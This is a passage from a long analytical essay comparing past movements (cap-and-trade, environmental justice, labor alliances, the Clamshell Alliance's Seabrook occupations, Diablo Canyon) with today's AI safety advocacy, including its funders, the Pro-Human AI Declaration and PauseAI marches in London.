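The bargaining also shaped the bill, which gave away about 85 percent of the permits in the early years, mostly to utilities and industry, to keep companies on board. Skocpol preferred a plan that would sell the permits and send the money to households. With 5 billion tons of permits at $28 each, the government would collect $140 billion, or about $450 for each of 310 million Americans. "Citizens could understand and trust this policy," she wrote. The bill was harder for voters to understand. The Congressional Budget Office put its net cost at about $175 per household in 2020, Republicans used a figure of more than $3,000, and few people could work out who was right. The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and Trade Post Mortems Overlook Fatal Flaw of Hide the Price* (2013) argues that concealing the price was the main mistake and that a plain carbon tax would have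 been easier to defend, though Skocpol thought a carbon tax was another insiders' bargain.

Many of the campaigners Skocpol interviewed blamed the recession, which had put jobs ahead of everything else. She answered that Congress passed health reform in the same recession. Her answer is incomplete, because people who fear losing their jobs have a reason to want guaranteed insurance but not more expensive electricity. Others blamed Obama for not leading, but he had helped round up the last votes in the House. When advocates asked for more in the Senate, his chief of staff told them "to get me some Republicans".

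In the House, 44 of the 255 Democrats who voted opposed the climate bill, many of them from coal and oil states, and it passed only because eight Republicans voted for it. If Senate Democrats had defected at the same rate, about ten of their 60 members would have voted no. The bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so its sponsors would have needed about ten Republicans, and they found none. Health reform did not face this problem, because all 60 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it on Christmas Eve 2009. Skocpol acknowledges the 60-vote rule and the regional split, but her comparison can't show that more organizing would have overcome them. Organizers might have kept some coal-state Democrats, but they are unlikely to have won over ten Republicans as well.

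Skocpol and her critics disagree less about party polarization than their dispute suggests. Society of Environmental Journalists' *Climate Change Inaction the Fault of Environmental Groups, Report Says* (2013) lists one reply titled "The Problem Wasn't the Green Groups". Skocpol protested in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that her report had named Republican extremism as the problem, and that a newspaper headline had turned the report into an attack on environmentalists. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* agrees with her about Republicans, but adds that much of the political elite had also missed the change in the party. In a passage DeSmog quotes, Skocpol included "the funders" among those who failed to notice that change. The Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that turned Republicans against compromise, did not exist when *Design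 to Win* appeared, and Skocpol admits that the insider plan looked reasonable at the time. The funders' more avoidable mistake was having so little else under way when that plan stopped working.

The climate campaigner Bill McKibben raised a different objection in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*. He argued that half a health care law still helps some patients, but a small carbon price might do too little, too late.

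Congress passed a large climate law in 2022 under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The law offered tax credits instead of putting a price on carbon, and every Republican voted against it. Its passage suggests that the filibuster and the visible cost of carbon pricing had been serious obstacles. Three years later Republicans used the same procedure to end many of the credits, even though much of the new investment had gone to their own districts. The law had thus passed without creating the kind of support that Skocpol wanted.

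AI campaigners also need Republican votes for federal legislation. In July 2026, Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). On the Democratic side, Tomorrow Together spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation, and will spend another $1.1 million to start researching how to talk to voters about AI (95.5 WSB, 2026, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda ahead of 2028*). A party analyst told the group's audience in Denver that voters of both parties want regulation. Cap and trade also had support in both parties, until Republican politicians found that opposing it was safer. Public First Action's job will get harder if Democrats make AI their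 issue.

### When the funder leaves

Ford cut back its support for public interest law in 1979, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Environmental Complex*. By then NRDC was recruiting members by mail. It had 50,000 members by 1985, and foundations supplied 40 percent of its revenue in 1987, according to Bridgespan (2007). Tobacco control also lost its main funder when the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation turned toward childhood obesity, pledging $500 million to that cause in 2007. But Michael Bloomberg was already giving large sums to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

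Groups that worked on nuclear weapons had neither a large membership nor a donor like Bloomberg. The MacArthur Foundation entered the field in the mid-1980s, after the great freeze march, and paid largely for research and expert policy work. Jenkins and Eckert had found the same order in civil rights, where foundation money followed protest. By the late 2010s MacArthur was supplying between a third and a half of all private money for nuclear policy. It aimed to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons and to shrink existing stocks. Its evaluators then reported that they saw no realistic path to that goal, and in 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after a last round of grants.

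Private funding for the field fell from roughly $50 million a year to around $30 million. In February 2022, while MacArthur was still paying out its last grants, Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026. More grants to American think tanks would not have changed Vladimir Putin's mind, but the field has lost people who know how to write and verify a treaty, and that will matter if the two governments decide they want one.

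MacArthur's reasoning was sound for a grant with a target, but it suits a field like arms control less well. Years can pass without progress before a change of leaders makes an agreement possible, as happened when Gorbachev took power.

AI safety groups suddenly lost a major donor in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. The FTX Future Fund, which he financed, had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes by that September. Some grantees never received money they had budgeted for, and others worried that the bankruptcy estate would demand back what they had been paid.

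### Who pays for AI risk advocacy

The largest funder of AI safety over the past decade has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has mostly funded research, fellowships and policy institutes. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and has since moved a stake reportedly worth about $500 million into a nonprofit. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board.

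Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his giving, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, most of it for work on AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, is funded largely by cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021, when it was worth about $665 million. In October 2025, ten foundations with broader interests, including Ford, MacArthur and Packard, promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a program that focuses on issues such as work, education and democracy rather than extinction.

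Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and many employees have promised shares to charity. If founders and staff put 1 percent of the company's stock into foundations, at the $2 trillion valuation discussed before its public offering, the endowment would be $20 billion. American foundations must pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, in this case $1 billion, or roughly thirty times what Tallinn's fund recommended in 2025. Even a small part of that, spent on AI policy, could exceed everything that campaigners now receive from other sources.

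Critics call such groups fronts, organizations that claim independence while serving a hidden sponsor. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, asking about their funders. One was Encode, a youth-founded group that was supporting a California AI safety law. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, replied that Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics. OpenAI said it had reason to ask who was behind groups that took Musk's side in court. That October, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening the public to get rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Dario Amodei answered that the California law, which Anthropic supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

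Philip Morris's National Smokers Alliance was a front in the full sense, but most AI groups are not. Tallinn's fund has supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposed treaty would stop Anthropic from building its most advanced models. Donors with Anthropic shares may still prefer moderate demands, perhaps without noticing. A testing requirement costs Anthropic money but may cost a smaller competitor more, whereas a freeze could wipe out much of the endowment that pays for the campaign. Irreplaceable doesn't name its donors, so outsiders can't compare its demands with its funders' interests.

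Unpaid volunteers have no such funder to consider. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. She suspended her degree, volunteers for PauseAI, and helped organize an emergency protest after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

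## Alliances with communities of color and labor unions

By the 1980s the environmental groups that the Ford Foundation had funded had lawyers, members and influence in Washington, but they had very few Black or Hispanic employees and took few cases from places where states and companies were burying hazardous waste. People in those places organized on their own, and in 1990 some of them accused the national groups of harming them.

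### From Warren County to the 1991 summit

In 1978 a waste hauler's crew worked at night along some 240 miles of North Carolina roads, dumping oil that contained PCBs, toxic chemicals used in electrical equipment. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil near Afton, in Warren County, which was poor and majority Black. White landowners objected first and then asked Black churches for help. When the trucks came in September 1982, residents lay down in the road, and over the following weeks police arrested more than 500 people. The state filled the landfill anyway, and spent about $18 million cleaning it up two decades later.

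Police also arrested Walter Fauntroy, the District of Columbia's delegate to Congress, who then asked congressional auditors to examine landfills across the Southeast. They found that three of the region's four commercial hazardous waste landfills were in mostly Black communities. The United Church of Christ, whose ministers had helped lead the protests, studied the question nationwide in *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987). People of color made up 12 percent of residents, on average, in ZIP codes with no commercial hazardous waste facility, 24 percent in those with one, and 38 percent in those with several or with one of the five largest landfills. Race was a better predictor of where facilities were located than income or home values.

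In 1994 researchers with a grant from the waste industry compared census tracts, which are smaller than ZIP codes, and found no such pattern. But a facility often stands at the edge of a tract, so they missed people living across the street. In 2007 Robert Bullard and three colleagues measured distances instead, and found that people of color made up 56 percent of residents within three kilometers of a facility and 30 percent of those farther away. Cheap land near a dump attracts poorer families, so these figures don't show whether the waste or the residents came first, though in Warren County the residents did.

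In January 1990 the Gulf Coast Tenants Organization in Louisiana wrote to ten of the largest environmental groups. In March the SouthWest Organizing Project in Albuquerque sent them a second letter with more than 100 signatures. The activists complained that the groups employed almost no people of color, took money from polluting companies, and spoke for communities they had never consulted. (The New York Times reported that Audubon had three Black employees on a staff of 315.) They also accused the groups of supporting cleanups "on the backs of working people", because some cleanups closed the plants where they worked. The Albuquerque activists gave the groups 60 days to stop operating in communities of color until people from those communities made up 35 to 40 percent of their staffs.

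Hundreds of activists met in Washington in October 1991 for the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit and adopted 17 principles. These include a demand for the right "to participate as equal partners at every level of decision-making" and a statement that no worker should have to choose between an unsafe job and unemployment. The heads of the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council attended, so the groups had at least noticed the letters.

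### What changed, and what a new president undid

In February 1994 President Clinton ordered every federal agency to identify and address the unusually heavy burdens that its decisions placed on minority and low-income communities. His order created no right that anyone could enforce in court, but it sometimes influenced decisions. A company wanted to build a uranium enrichment plant between two Black settlements near Homer, Louisiana. Lawyers from the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, one of the groups Ford had financed, represented the residents. In 1997 a federal licensing board refused the license, partly because of Clinton's order, and the company dropped the project the next year.

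The national groups changed their hiring more slowly. In 2014 the sociologist Dorceta Taylor reported that people of color, by then more than a third of Americans, held no more than 16 percent of the jobs in the environmental organizations she surveyed and less than 12 percent of the leadership positions. Some large groups have hired more since then. Foundations were also slow to fund environmental justice groups. A 2020 study of twelve large environmental funders found that only about 1 percent of the $1.34 billion they granted in the Midwest and on the Gulf Coast over two years went to such groups. The biggest increase in funding came from Congress, which included about $3 billion for polluted and low-income communities in the 2022 climate law.

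President Trump revoked Clinton's environmental justice order on January 21, 2025, his second day back in office. The Environmental Protection Agency then moved to close its environmental justice offices and canceled nearly 800 grants, most of them for environmental justice work. In July, Congress repealed the grant program and took back the money the agency had not yet committed. Clinton's order had survived George W. Bush's presidency and Trump's first term, so it was less fragile than it now looks. Still, Trump could not revoke New Jersey's 2020 law, which requires the state to refuse permits for some new polluting facilities in neighborhoods that already have too many.

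### Unions and environmentalists

Tony Mazzocchi, an official of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers, thought that workers and environmentalists had the same problem, because factory workers had usually breathed the fumes before they drifted over a neighborhood. In 1969 he began holding meetings where chemical workers described their symptoms to scientists. He took their testimony to Congress, which passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970. When his union struck against Shell over health and safety in 1973, environmental groups backed a boycott of the company.

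Companies usually answered such demands by threatening to close the plant. Mazzocchi later proposed a "Superfund for workers", which would have paid several years of wages and tuition to people who lost their jobs to environmental rules. Congress never created it. He narrowly lost elections for his union's presidency in 1979 and 1981, partly because members feared they would lose work because of his politics.

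The United Auto Workers was the largest donor to the first Earth Day, in 1970, according to Denis Hayes, who coordinated it. Seven years later the union helped the carmakers persuade Congress to postpone limits on exhaust fumes. Its members wanted clean air as much as before, but the carmakers had told them the limits would shut assembly lines.

In November 1999, some 40,000 people protested in Seattle against the World Trade Organization. Union members marched near environmentalists dressed as sea turtles, who objected to a ruling against an American law that protected turtles from shrimp nets. "Teamsters and turtles" became a slogan for the alliance. Both groups disliked trade rules that could override American law, but they had no joint program. In 2001 the Teamsters lobbied for oil drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge.

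The BlueGreen Alliance, which the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club founded in 2006, called for public investment in clean energy. This could increase demand for steel, since a large wind turbine contains 200 tons or more of it. Other unions joined, including the Laborers, who build pipelines as well as wind farms.

The Keystone XL pipeline would have carried oil from the Canadian tar sands toward the Gulf Coast. Its owner had promised the work to four unions, including the Laborers. Environmentalists wanted President Obama to block it because extracting this oil causes unusually high emissions. The BlueGreen Alliance took no position, but some of its member unions backed Obama when he refused a permit in January 2012. The Laborers left the alliance two days later, and their president, Terry O'Sullivan, called the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council "job killers".

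The State Department later estimated that building the pipeline would take about 3,900 worker-years and that running it would support about 50 jobs. Environmentalists quoted the operating figure, but the Laborers cared about the construction figure because construction workers move from one temporary job to the next. The unions that supported Obama had no members waiting to build the pipeline, so he had asked nothing of them.

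The 2022 climate law dealt with that problem more carefully. A company that built a $100 million solar farm could claim a tax credit of $6 million. If it paid the prevailing local wage and employed enough apprentices, the credit rose to $30 million. With the extra $24 million, a company that would otherwise spend $20 million on wages could double them and still gain $4 million. Environmentalists got more solar farms, and building unions, which had long complained that solar work paid badly, got better jobs.

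In June 2025, as the Senate prepared to end many of these credits, Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions, said the bill could be "the biggest job-killing bill in the history of this country" and compared it to canceling more than 1,000 Keystone pipelines. The Senate passed it by one vote. To keep the credit, solar and wind projects had to start construction by July 4, 2026, or be finished by the end of 2027. The wage and apprenticeship terms still apply to nuclear plants, geothermal wells and batteries, whose credits Republicans mostly kept.

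### When the rule fails

The activists of 1990 and the Laborers of 2012 had different complaints, but both suggest that partners stay when they help choose the demand and it doesn't harm them. At Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant, those conditions weren't enough to keep the partners together. In 2016 the plant's owner, two large environmental groups and the electricians' local union agreed to close it by 2025. The union helped write the agreement, which set aside $350 million to retain and retrain workers. In 2022 the state, short of electricity, offered to keep the plant open until 2030. The union supported the extension, while Friends of the Earth, which had also signed the agreement, sued the owner for breaking it.

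The union had accepted closure when it expected the plant to close anyway. Once the state offered to keep the plant running, the same agreement meant giving up good jobs. Partners compare a demand with their best alternative, which can change long after they sign an agreement.

A campaign can also keep its partners and still lose. In 2016 Washington State voters rejected a carbon tax, 59 to 41 percent. Unions and groups representing communities of color had refused to back it, saying the people who wrote it hadn't consulted them. Many of those groups then helped write a carbon fee that would have put money into their own communities. Voters rejected it in 2018, 57 to 43 percent, after opponents spent $31 million, most of it from oil companies. The broader coalition may have added a few points of support, though the two measures also differed in other ways.

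### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute tried to involve partners from the start when it organized the Pro-Human AI Declaration. About 90 political, religious and union leaders met at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 without knowing who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The March 4 press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), reports that participants wrote the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The declaration has 33 principles, not the 34 that Dawn counted.

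The first endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) included Steve Bannon, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, the group Reagan had asked to oppose the nuclear freeze. By late November the declaration listed 908 people and 313 organizations. They wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. They also wanted off-switches, labels on AI-generated content, safety tests for chatbots, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. In a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69 percent supported the superintelligence ban.

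Signing the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) takes less agreement than it appears to, because signatories endorse only "the spirit" of its principles. They include Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft hired in 2024 to run its AI division. Partners also describe the text in their own ways. Ekō, a campaign group, collects public signatures for it, and its *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) introduces the text as a fight against billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Bannon may have signed for a different reason.

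The 33 principles don't mention human extinction, a treaty with China, collective bargaining, racial discrimination, or data centers and the electricity, water and air pollution that people near them complain about. The closest parallel to Warren County today may be Boxtown, a mostly Black part of Memphis near a data center owned by Musk's company xAI. In June 2025 the NAACP gave notice that it would sue xAI for running gas turbines there without air permits. The company said that local rules exempted temporary turbines. The principles would offer little help to residents who want the turbines removed.

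The AFL-CIO's research arm signed but attached its own statement asking for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, a voice for workers in AI research and enforcement of civil rights. These additions suggest the union's representatives had some influence in New Orleans but not enough to get their main demands into the signed text.

The silence on data centers probably made it easier for labor to sign, because unions disagree about them. Nurses, professors and flight attendants support a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause data center construction, according to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*. The building trades oppose it, and Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, wants "guardrails" but not a moratorium. McGarvey, who had defended the solar credits a year earlier,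 attended the groundbreaking for an OpenAI data center in Michigan.

*AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that AI companies and unions formed an alliance in September 2026 to support data center construction. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, the alliance will start work in seven states and includes seven unions, among them the electricians and the plumbers. A critic at the environmental group Food & Water Watch replied that only about 23,000 people worked permanently in American data centers in 2024. Environmentalists had used the same kind of figure against the Keystone pipeline without persuading the Laborers' union.

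Other unions fear losing work to AI. The Teamsters want to ban self-driving trucks that have no person aboard. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, quotes Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at a Cornell center: "One loses, the other might gain." AI safety groups are therefore unlikely to ally with all of labor on any demand that stops data center construction. A freeze on training larger models would probably reduce construction too, since companies build many data centers for that training. Rules on testing and liability would leave the electricians most of their work.

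### The London march

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI's British branch and a new group, Pull the Plug, marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI fears that future systems will kill everyone. Pull the Plug, whose founders include a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, objects to harms that AI causes now. The march peaked at about 300 people, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

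PauseAI and Pull the Plug kept separate demands. PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to say they would pause if every other company did and independent auditors checked. Pull the Plug wanted the government to be bound by citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and make recommendations. PauseAI also kept its own signup page, so neither group had to campaign or pay for the other's demand.

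The speeches mixed extinction risk with other concerns. A lecturer who had won a lawsuit against Apple talked mostly about corporate power, and others talked about artists, children and autonomous weapons. The participant who disliked the tone wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) that the few references to extinction were overshadowed, though he thought well of PauseAI's organizers. At the discussion afterwards, three of the six people at his table worried mainly about extinction. Another table could agree only that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp.

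PauseAI's organizers were happier with the march. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls it a great success, with PauseAI and Pull the Plug equally represented. A commenter who had looked at signups guessed that Pull the Plug supporters outnumbered PauseAI's three to one. Nobody counted, and many of the marchers may have belonged to neither group.

On November 21, PauseAI's British branch organized another march, to Downing Street. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported "hundreds" of people, many with placards about extinction. By then, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction in the news. Far fewer people had heard the warning about extinction in February, so the two similar-looking turnouts can't show what Pull the Plug added then.

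### Whether other causes crowd out catastrophe

Besides worrying that a popular movement would make unworkable proposals, Anton Leicht argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that if advocates take up everyone's complaints, negotiators will drop extinction risk from whatever law finally passes. Alex McCoy, who handles alliances with the left for the group Humans First, replies that Congress will write a law about AI anyway, and that the organized groups that turn up will decide what it contains. Because extinction ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, advocates focused on it have little to lose by joining with others. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on the risk, calls jobs and data centers "side roads" to the same destination.

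McCoy is right that a small group of experts can't pass much alone, but that doesn't answer Leicht. The AFL-CIO's statement on the Pro-Human declaration lists eight policies it wants from government, and none of them concerns superintelligence. If Congress offered unions those policies in exchange for giving up the superintelligence ban, they would have good reason to accept, and could do so without changing their minds about anything they signed.

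The wage terms in the 2022 climate law suggest a way to reduce this danger. Congress put them inside the tax credit, so a senator couldn't vote for the higher credit without the wage terms. The Pro-Human declaration puts its two kinds of testing in separate principles. One asks for chatbots to be tested for effects such as suicidal thoughts, and the other asks for independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone builds them. Congress could easily pass the first and ignore the second. If one agency had to do both before a company could release a model, parents' groups and people who fear extinction would both defend the same budget and inspectors.

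## Reactor site occupations and the effect of radical groups

PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together in London in February 2026, but they disagree about tactics. PauseAI keeps to lawful protest, while Pull the Plug favors direct action, in which protesters obstruct something themselves instead of asking a government or company to stop it. In the late 1970s, a dispute over direct action split the Clamshell Alliance, the New England antinuclear group that had made the tactic popular.

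### The occupation of Seabrook

In July 1976 federal regulators approved a nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, which the town had voted against. Activists from several states formed the Clamshell Alliance that month and planned to occupy the construction site, as thousands of West Germans had done at Wyhl the year before. Police arrested 18 people at the first attempt, on August 1, and about 180 at the second, three weeks later. More than 2,000 people came for the third, on April 30, 1977.

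Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook*, an account by participants, explains how the occupiers kept order without commanders. Everyone first took five to seven hours of nonviolence training, which included playing the police. Trainees then formed affinity groups of 8 to 15 people who marched, camped and made decisions together. Each group had a medic, someone to talk to reporters, someone to watch for troublemakers, a supporter who stayed off the site, and a "spoke" who carried the group's views to a council for the whole occupation. The alliance also gave the police its plans in advance, which made panic on either side less likely.

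Police arrested 1,414 people. Hundreds refused to post bail, so the state held them in National Guard armories for almost two weeks. They ran workshops on energy and talent shows, one judged by guardsmen, until the state released 550 of them without bail. *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey, 1986), a study by a researcher who attended the alliance's meetings, reports that some three dozen similar groups formed around the country within a year. But The Nation's *High Tension in the Energy Debate* (1977) gave part of the credit to the "ill-considered response" of state officials. Few reporters would have stayed for two weeks if Governor Meldrim Thomson had given each trespasser a summons and a bus ticket.

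### How consensus gave minorities a veto

The alliance made decisions by consensus, adopting a proposal only if nobody blocked it. Members thought industry and government had forced reactors on people without their consent, and they didn't want to treat one another the same way by outvoting a minority.

A local group discussed each proposal, often for three or four hours, and passed it to one of 13 regions if nobody blocked it. The region's spokesperson then took it to the monthly meeting of the Coordinating Committee. Spokespersons could not bargain because they could only report what their groups had agreed. If one region objected, the proposal went back to the local groups, and everyone waited for the next meeting. A decision by the whole alliance took at least two months, and a single person could stop it at any level.

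*Blocking Progress* (Ryan 2012, first published in 1982) describes the same trouble in a southern California group. Consensus worked very well in Ryan's local chapter of ten people, but at regional meetings proposals went back and forth for months. Size explains much of the difference. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance of blocking a proposal. The chance that nobody blocks it is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, in a group of ten, but 22 percent in a group of 150 and less than one in a million in a group of 1,400. Real members influence one another and often give way, so this exaggerates the difficulty, but it shows why a rule that suits a small group can paralyze a large one.

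Ryan's conclusion that consensus "turns majority rule into minority rule" holds only when the minority can withstand pressure. Diane Clancy, who helped run the nonviolence training, recalls a minority that gave in to pressure in the Clamshell Alliance's *Western Massachusetts Region Clamshell, Trainers, and MNS*. At a meeting of several hundred members after the 1977 occupation, people who lived near Seabrook warned that their neighbors would not support another one. Two men from New York who had missed the first occupation wanted one anyway. Clancy and two other women blocked the plan for about three hours while organizers took turns begging them to stop. The women gave in at around three in the morning. Clancy was writing long after events had proved her right, so her account may make the meeting seem tidier than it was, but other members also complained of "consensus by attrition".

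Once the women gave in and the alliance agreed to occupy Seabrook again in June 1978, anyone who wanted the occupation could now block a proposal to cancel it, because the group's earlier decision stood if a new proposal failed.

By May 1978 more than 5,000 people had trained for the occupation. But local newspapers were calling the protesters terrorists, and some landowners had received threats for offering them places to camp. The state's attorney general, Thomas Rath, then offered the site for a legal three-day rally, provided everyone left afterward. The alliance had no time for its usual local meetings, so the Coordinating Committee accepted on its own authority. Nearly 20,000 people came, including many local residents who would never have joined an illegal protest, according to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, by a former member of the alliance's staff.

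Members who had wanted an occupation formed a caucus called Clams for Democracy and accused the committee of elitism. They were right under the alliance's rules, but the committee was also right that refusing the offer would have lost the landowners' support, and the occupiers had nowhere else to camp. In January 1979, members brought 55 proposals to a congress and passed none.

In March more than 150 members met in Worcester, Massachusetts, to change their consensus rule. Some wanted an 80 percent vote to settle deadlocks. Others were shocked that such a vote could overrule 30 of the people present, and the meeting settled on 90 percent. When the facilitator asked for formal objections to the new rule, five people raised their hands. She asked each of them whether she could record the objection without letting it block the decision. All five agreed, and people cheered and hugged one another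 because consensus had worked.

Three months later the alliance's decision process failed again. One faction wanted to cut the fences at Seabrook and wear helmets and gas masks, while others argued that cutting a fence was violent. Neither side could get the required 90 percent, so the alliance let the first faction form a separate organization, the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which made decisions by a 75 percent vote. In October 1979 the coalition brought 3,000 people to the fences. About 400 police officers drove them back with tear gas, water cannons and clubs, and arrested nobody. Another attempt in May 1980 also failed. By then Hugh Gallen had replaced Thomson as governor, and he did not repeat Thomson's mistake of filling the armories with arrested protesters.

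In January 1980 the alliance tried to win the militants back by agreeing to support any protest without "violence against people", as The Harvard Crimson's *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics* reported. By early 1982 both the alliance and the militants' coalition had stopped meeting. Making decisions by consensus worsened and prolonged the quarrel, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't stop the plant, since the coalition made decisions faster and did no better. Once the state refused to make mass arrests, neither group had a good way to keep the public's attention.

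### The blockade at Diablo Canyon

Californians founded the Abalone Alliance in 1977 to stop Pacific Gas and Electric's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. It copied the Clamshell Alliance's affinity groups and consensus rule, and had similar trouble making statewide decisions. By September 1981 it had 71 member groups. That month its members blocked the plant's gates for two weeks, and police arrested about 1,900 people, more than at any earlier American protest against nuclear power. More than 10,000 people rallied in support, according to *40th Anniversary* (2023) by Mothers for Peace, a local women's group that had fought the plant in licensing hearings. During the blockade, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the plant for low-power tests. The company told reporters that the protesters had "absolutely no effect", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Diablo Canyon blockade*.

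On the day the last protesters left, the company disclosed an error. Engineers had used the diagrams for one of the plant's two mirror-image reactors to design earthquake bracing for the other. Pacific Standard's *The No Nukes That Turned to Slow Nukes* reports that a junior pipe analyst found the mistake and that the commission halted the start-up hours before workers were due to load fuel. The commission later suspended the license. Checks and repairs took about three years and cost roughly $3 billion, and the plant began producing power in 1984.

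The analyst cost the company far more than the blockade did. If the company was paying 15 percent interest on the $2.3 billion it had already spent, two weeks of delay would have cost about $13 million, and three years about $1 billion, not counting repairs. The blockaders probably didn't cause even two weeks of delay. Mothers for Peace and other legal opponents more plausibly contributed to the longer delay. The company had added the bracing because geologists had found an earthquake fault offshore, and the opponents had spent years making regulators take that fault seriously.

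### Why reactor orders stopped

Slower demand and costlier borrowing had brought on the collapse in American reactor orders before the Clamshell Alliance existed, so the site occupations can't have started it. Opponents may still have helped to finish off plants already in financial trouble.

At Seabrook they did so mainly through electricity bills. The plant's main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, wanted customers to pay for the reactors while it was still building them. Gallen beat Thomson in 1978 largely by opposing the higher rates, and the state banned such charges the following year. The company had to borrow instead, as interest rates reached record levels. It cancelled the second reactor and, in 1988, went bankrupt. The first reactor opened in 1990, and the project had cost almost seven times the original estimate of nearly $1 billion, according to the Global Nonviolent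 Action Database's *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989*. Clamshell members had also campaigned against the rate increases, but voters could see the increases on their bills without the group's help.

In 1977, tens of thousands of people marched on a reactor site at Malville, France, and a police grenade killed one of them. France still went on to build more than 50 reactors. Its state-owned utility could borrow with the government's backing, and local objectors had few ways to delay a license. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt, in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), compared the anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States, and argued that their results depended heavily on how much access each country's institutions gave to opponents. American opponents had plenty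 of access, and the companies they faced were short of cash.

In 1976, California legislators passed a moratorium on new reactors that is still in force. They did so days before voters rejected, by about two to one, a stricter ballot measure that could have shut existing plants. Some legislators wanted the moratorium to give moderate voters a reason to oppose the measure. This was a radical flank effect, but it came from a ballot measure, and occupations played no part in it.

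### Experiments on radical flanks

Nobody measured whether the fence-cutters at Seabrook made the Clamshell Alliance look more reasonable or hurt its reputation. Researchers have tested both possibilities on other movements.

Herbert Haines's *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) tracked the outside income of seven civil rights organizations from 1957 to 1970. As some groups turned to Black Power and riots broke out in the cities, moderate organizations received much more money. The National Urban League's outside income rose from about $2 million in 1965 to about $14 million in 1970, while the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which had become more radical, lost most of its donors. Haines concluded that radicals had helped moderates raise money. But he had no comparison group, and in the same years the federal government began paying for job training and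 a new president of the Ford Foundation made race a priority. The moderates would probably have received some of the money without the riots, though the riots may have been one reason for the new policies.

Experiments can rule out such coincidences. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments, on animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 participants. Participants read about a moderate group and about another group in the same movement, which used either radical or moderate tactics and had either a radical or a moderate agenda. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, increased support for the moderate group, because participants saw it as less extreme by comparison and identified with it more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. The experiments measured average questionnaire ratings, so they don't show how many people would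 have donated or voted differently.

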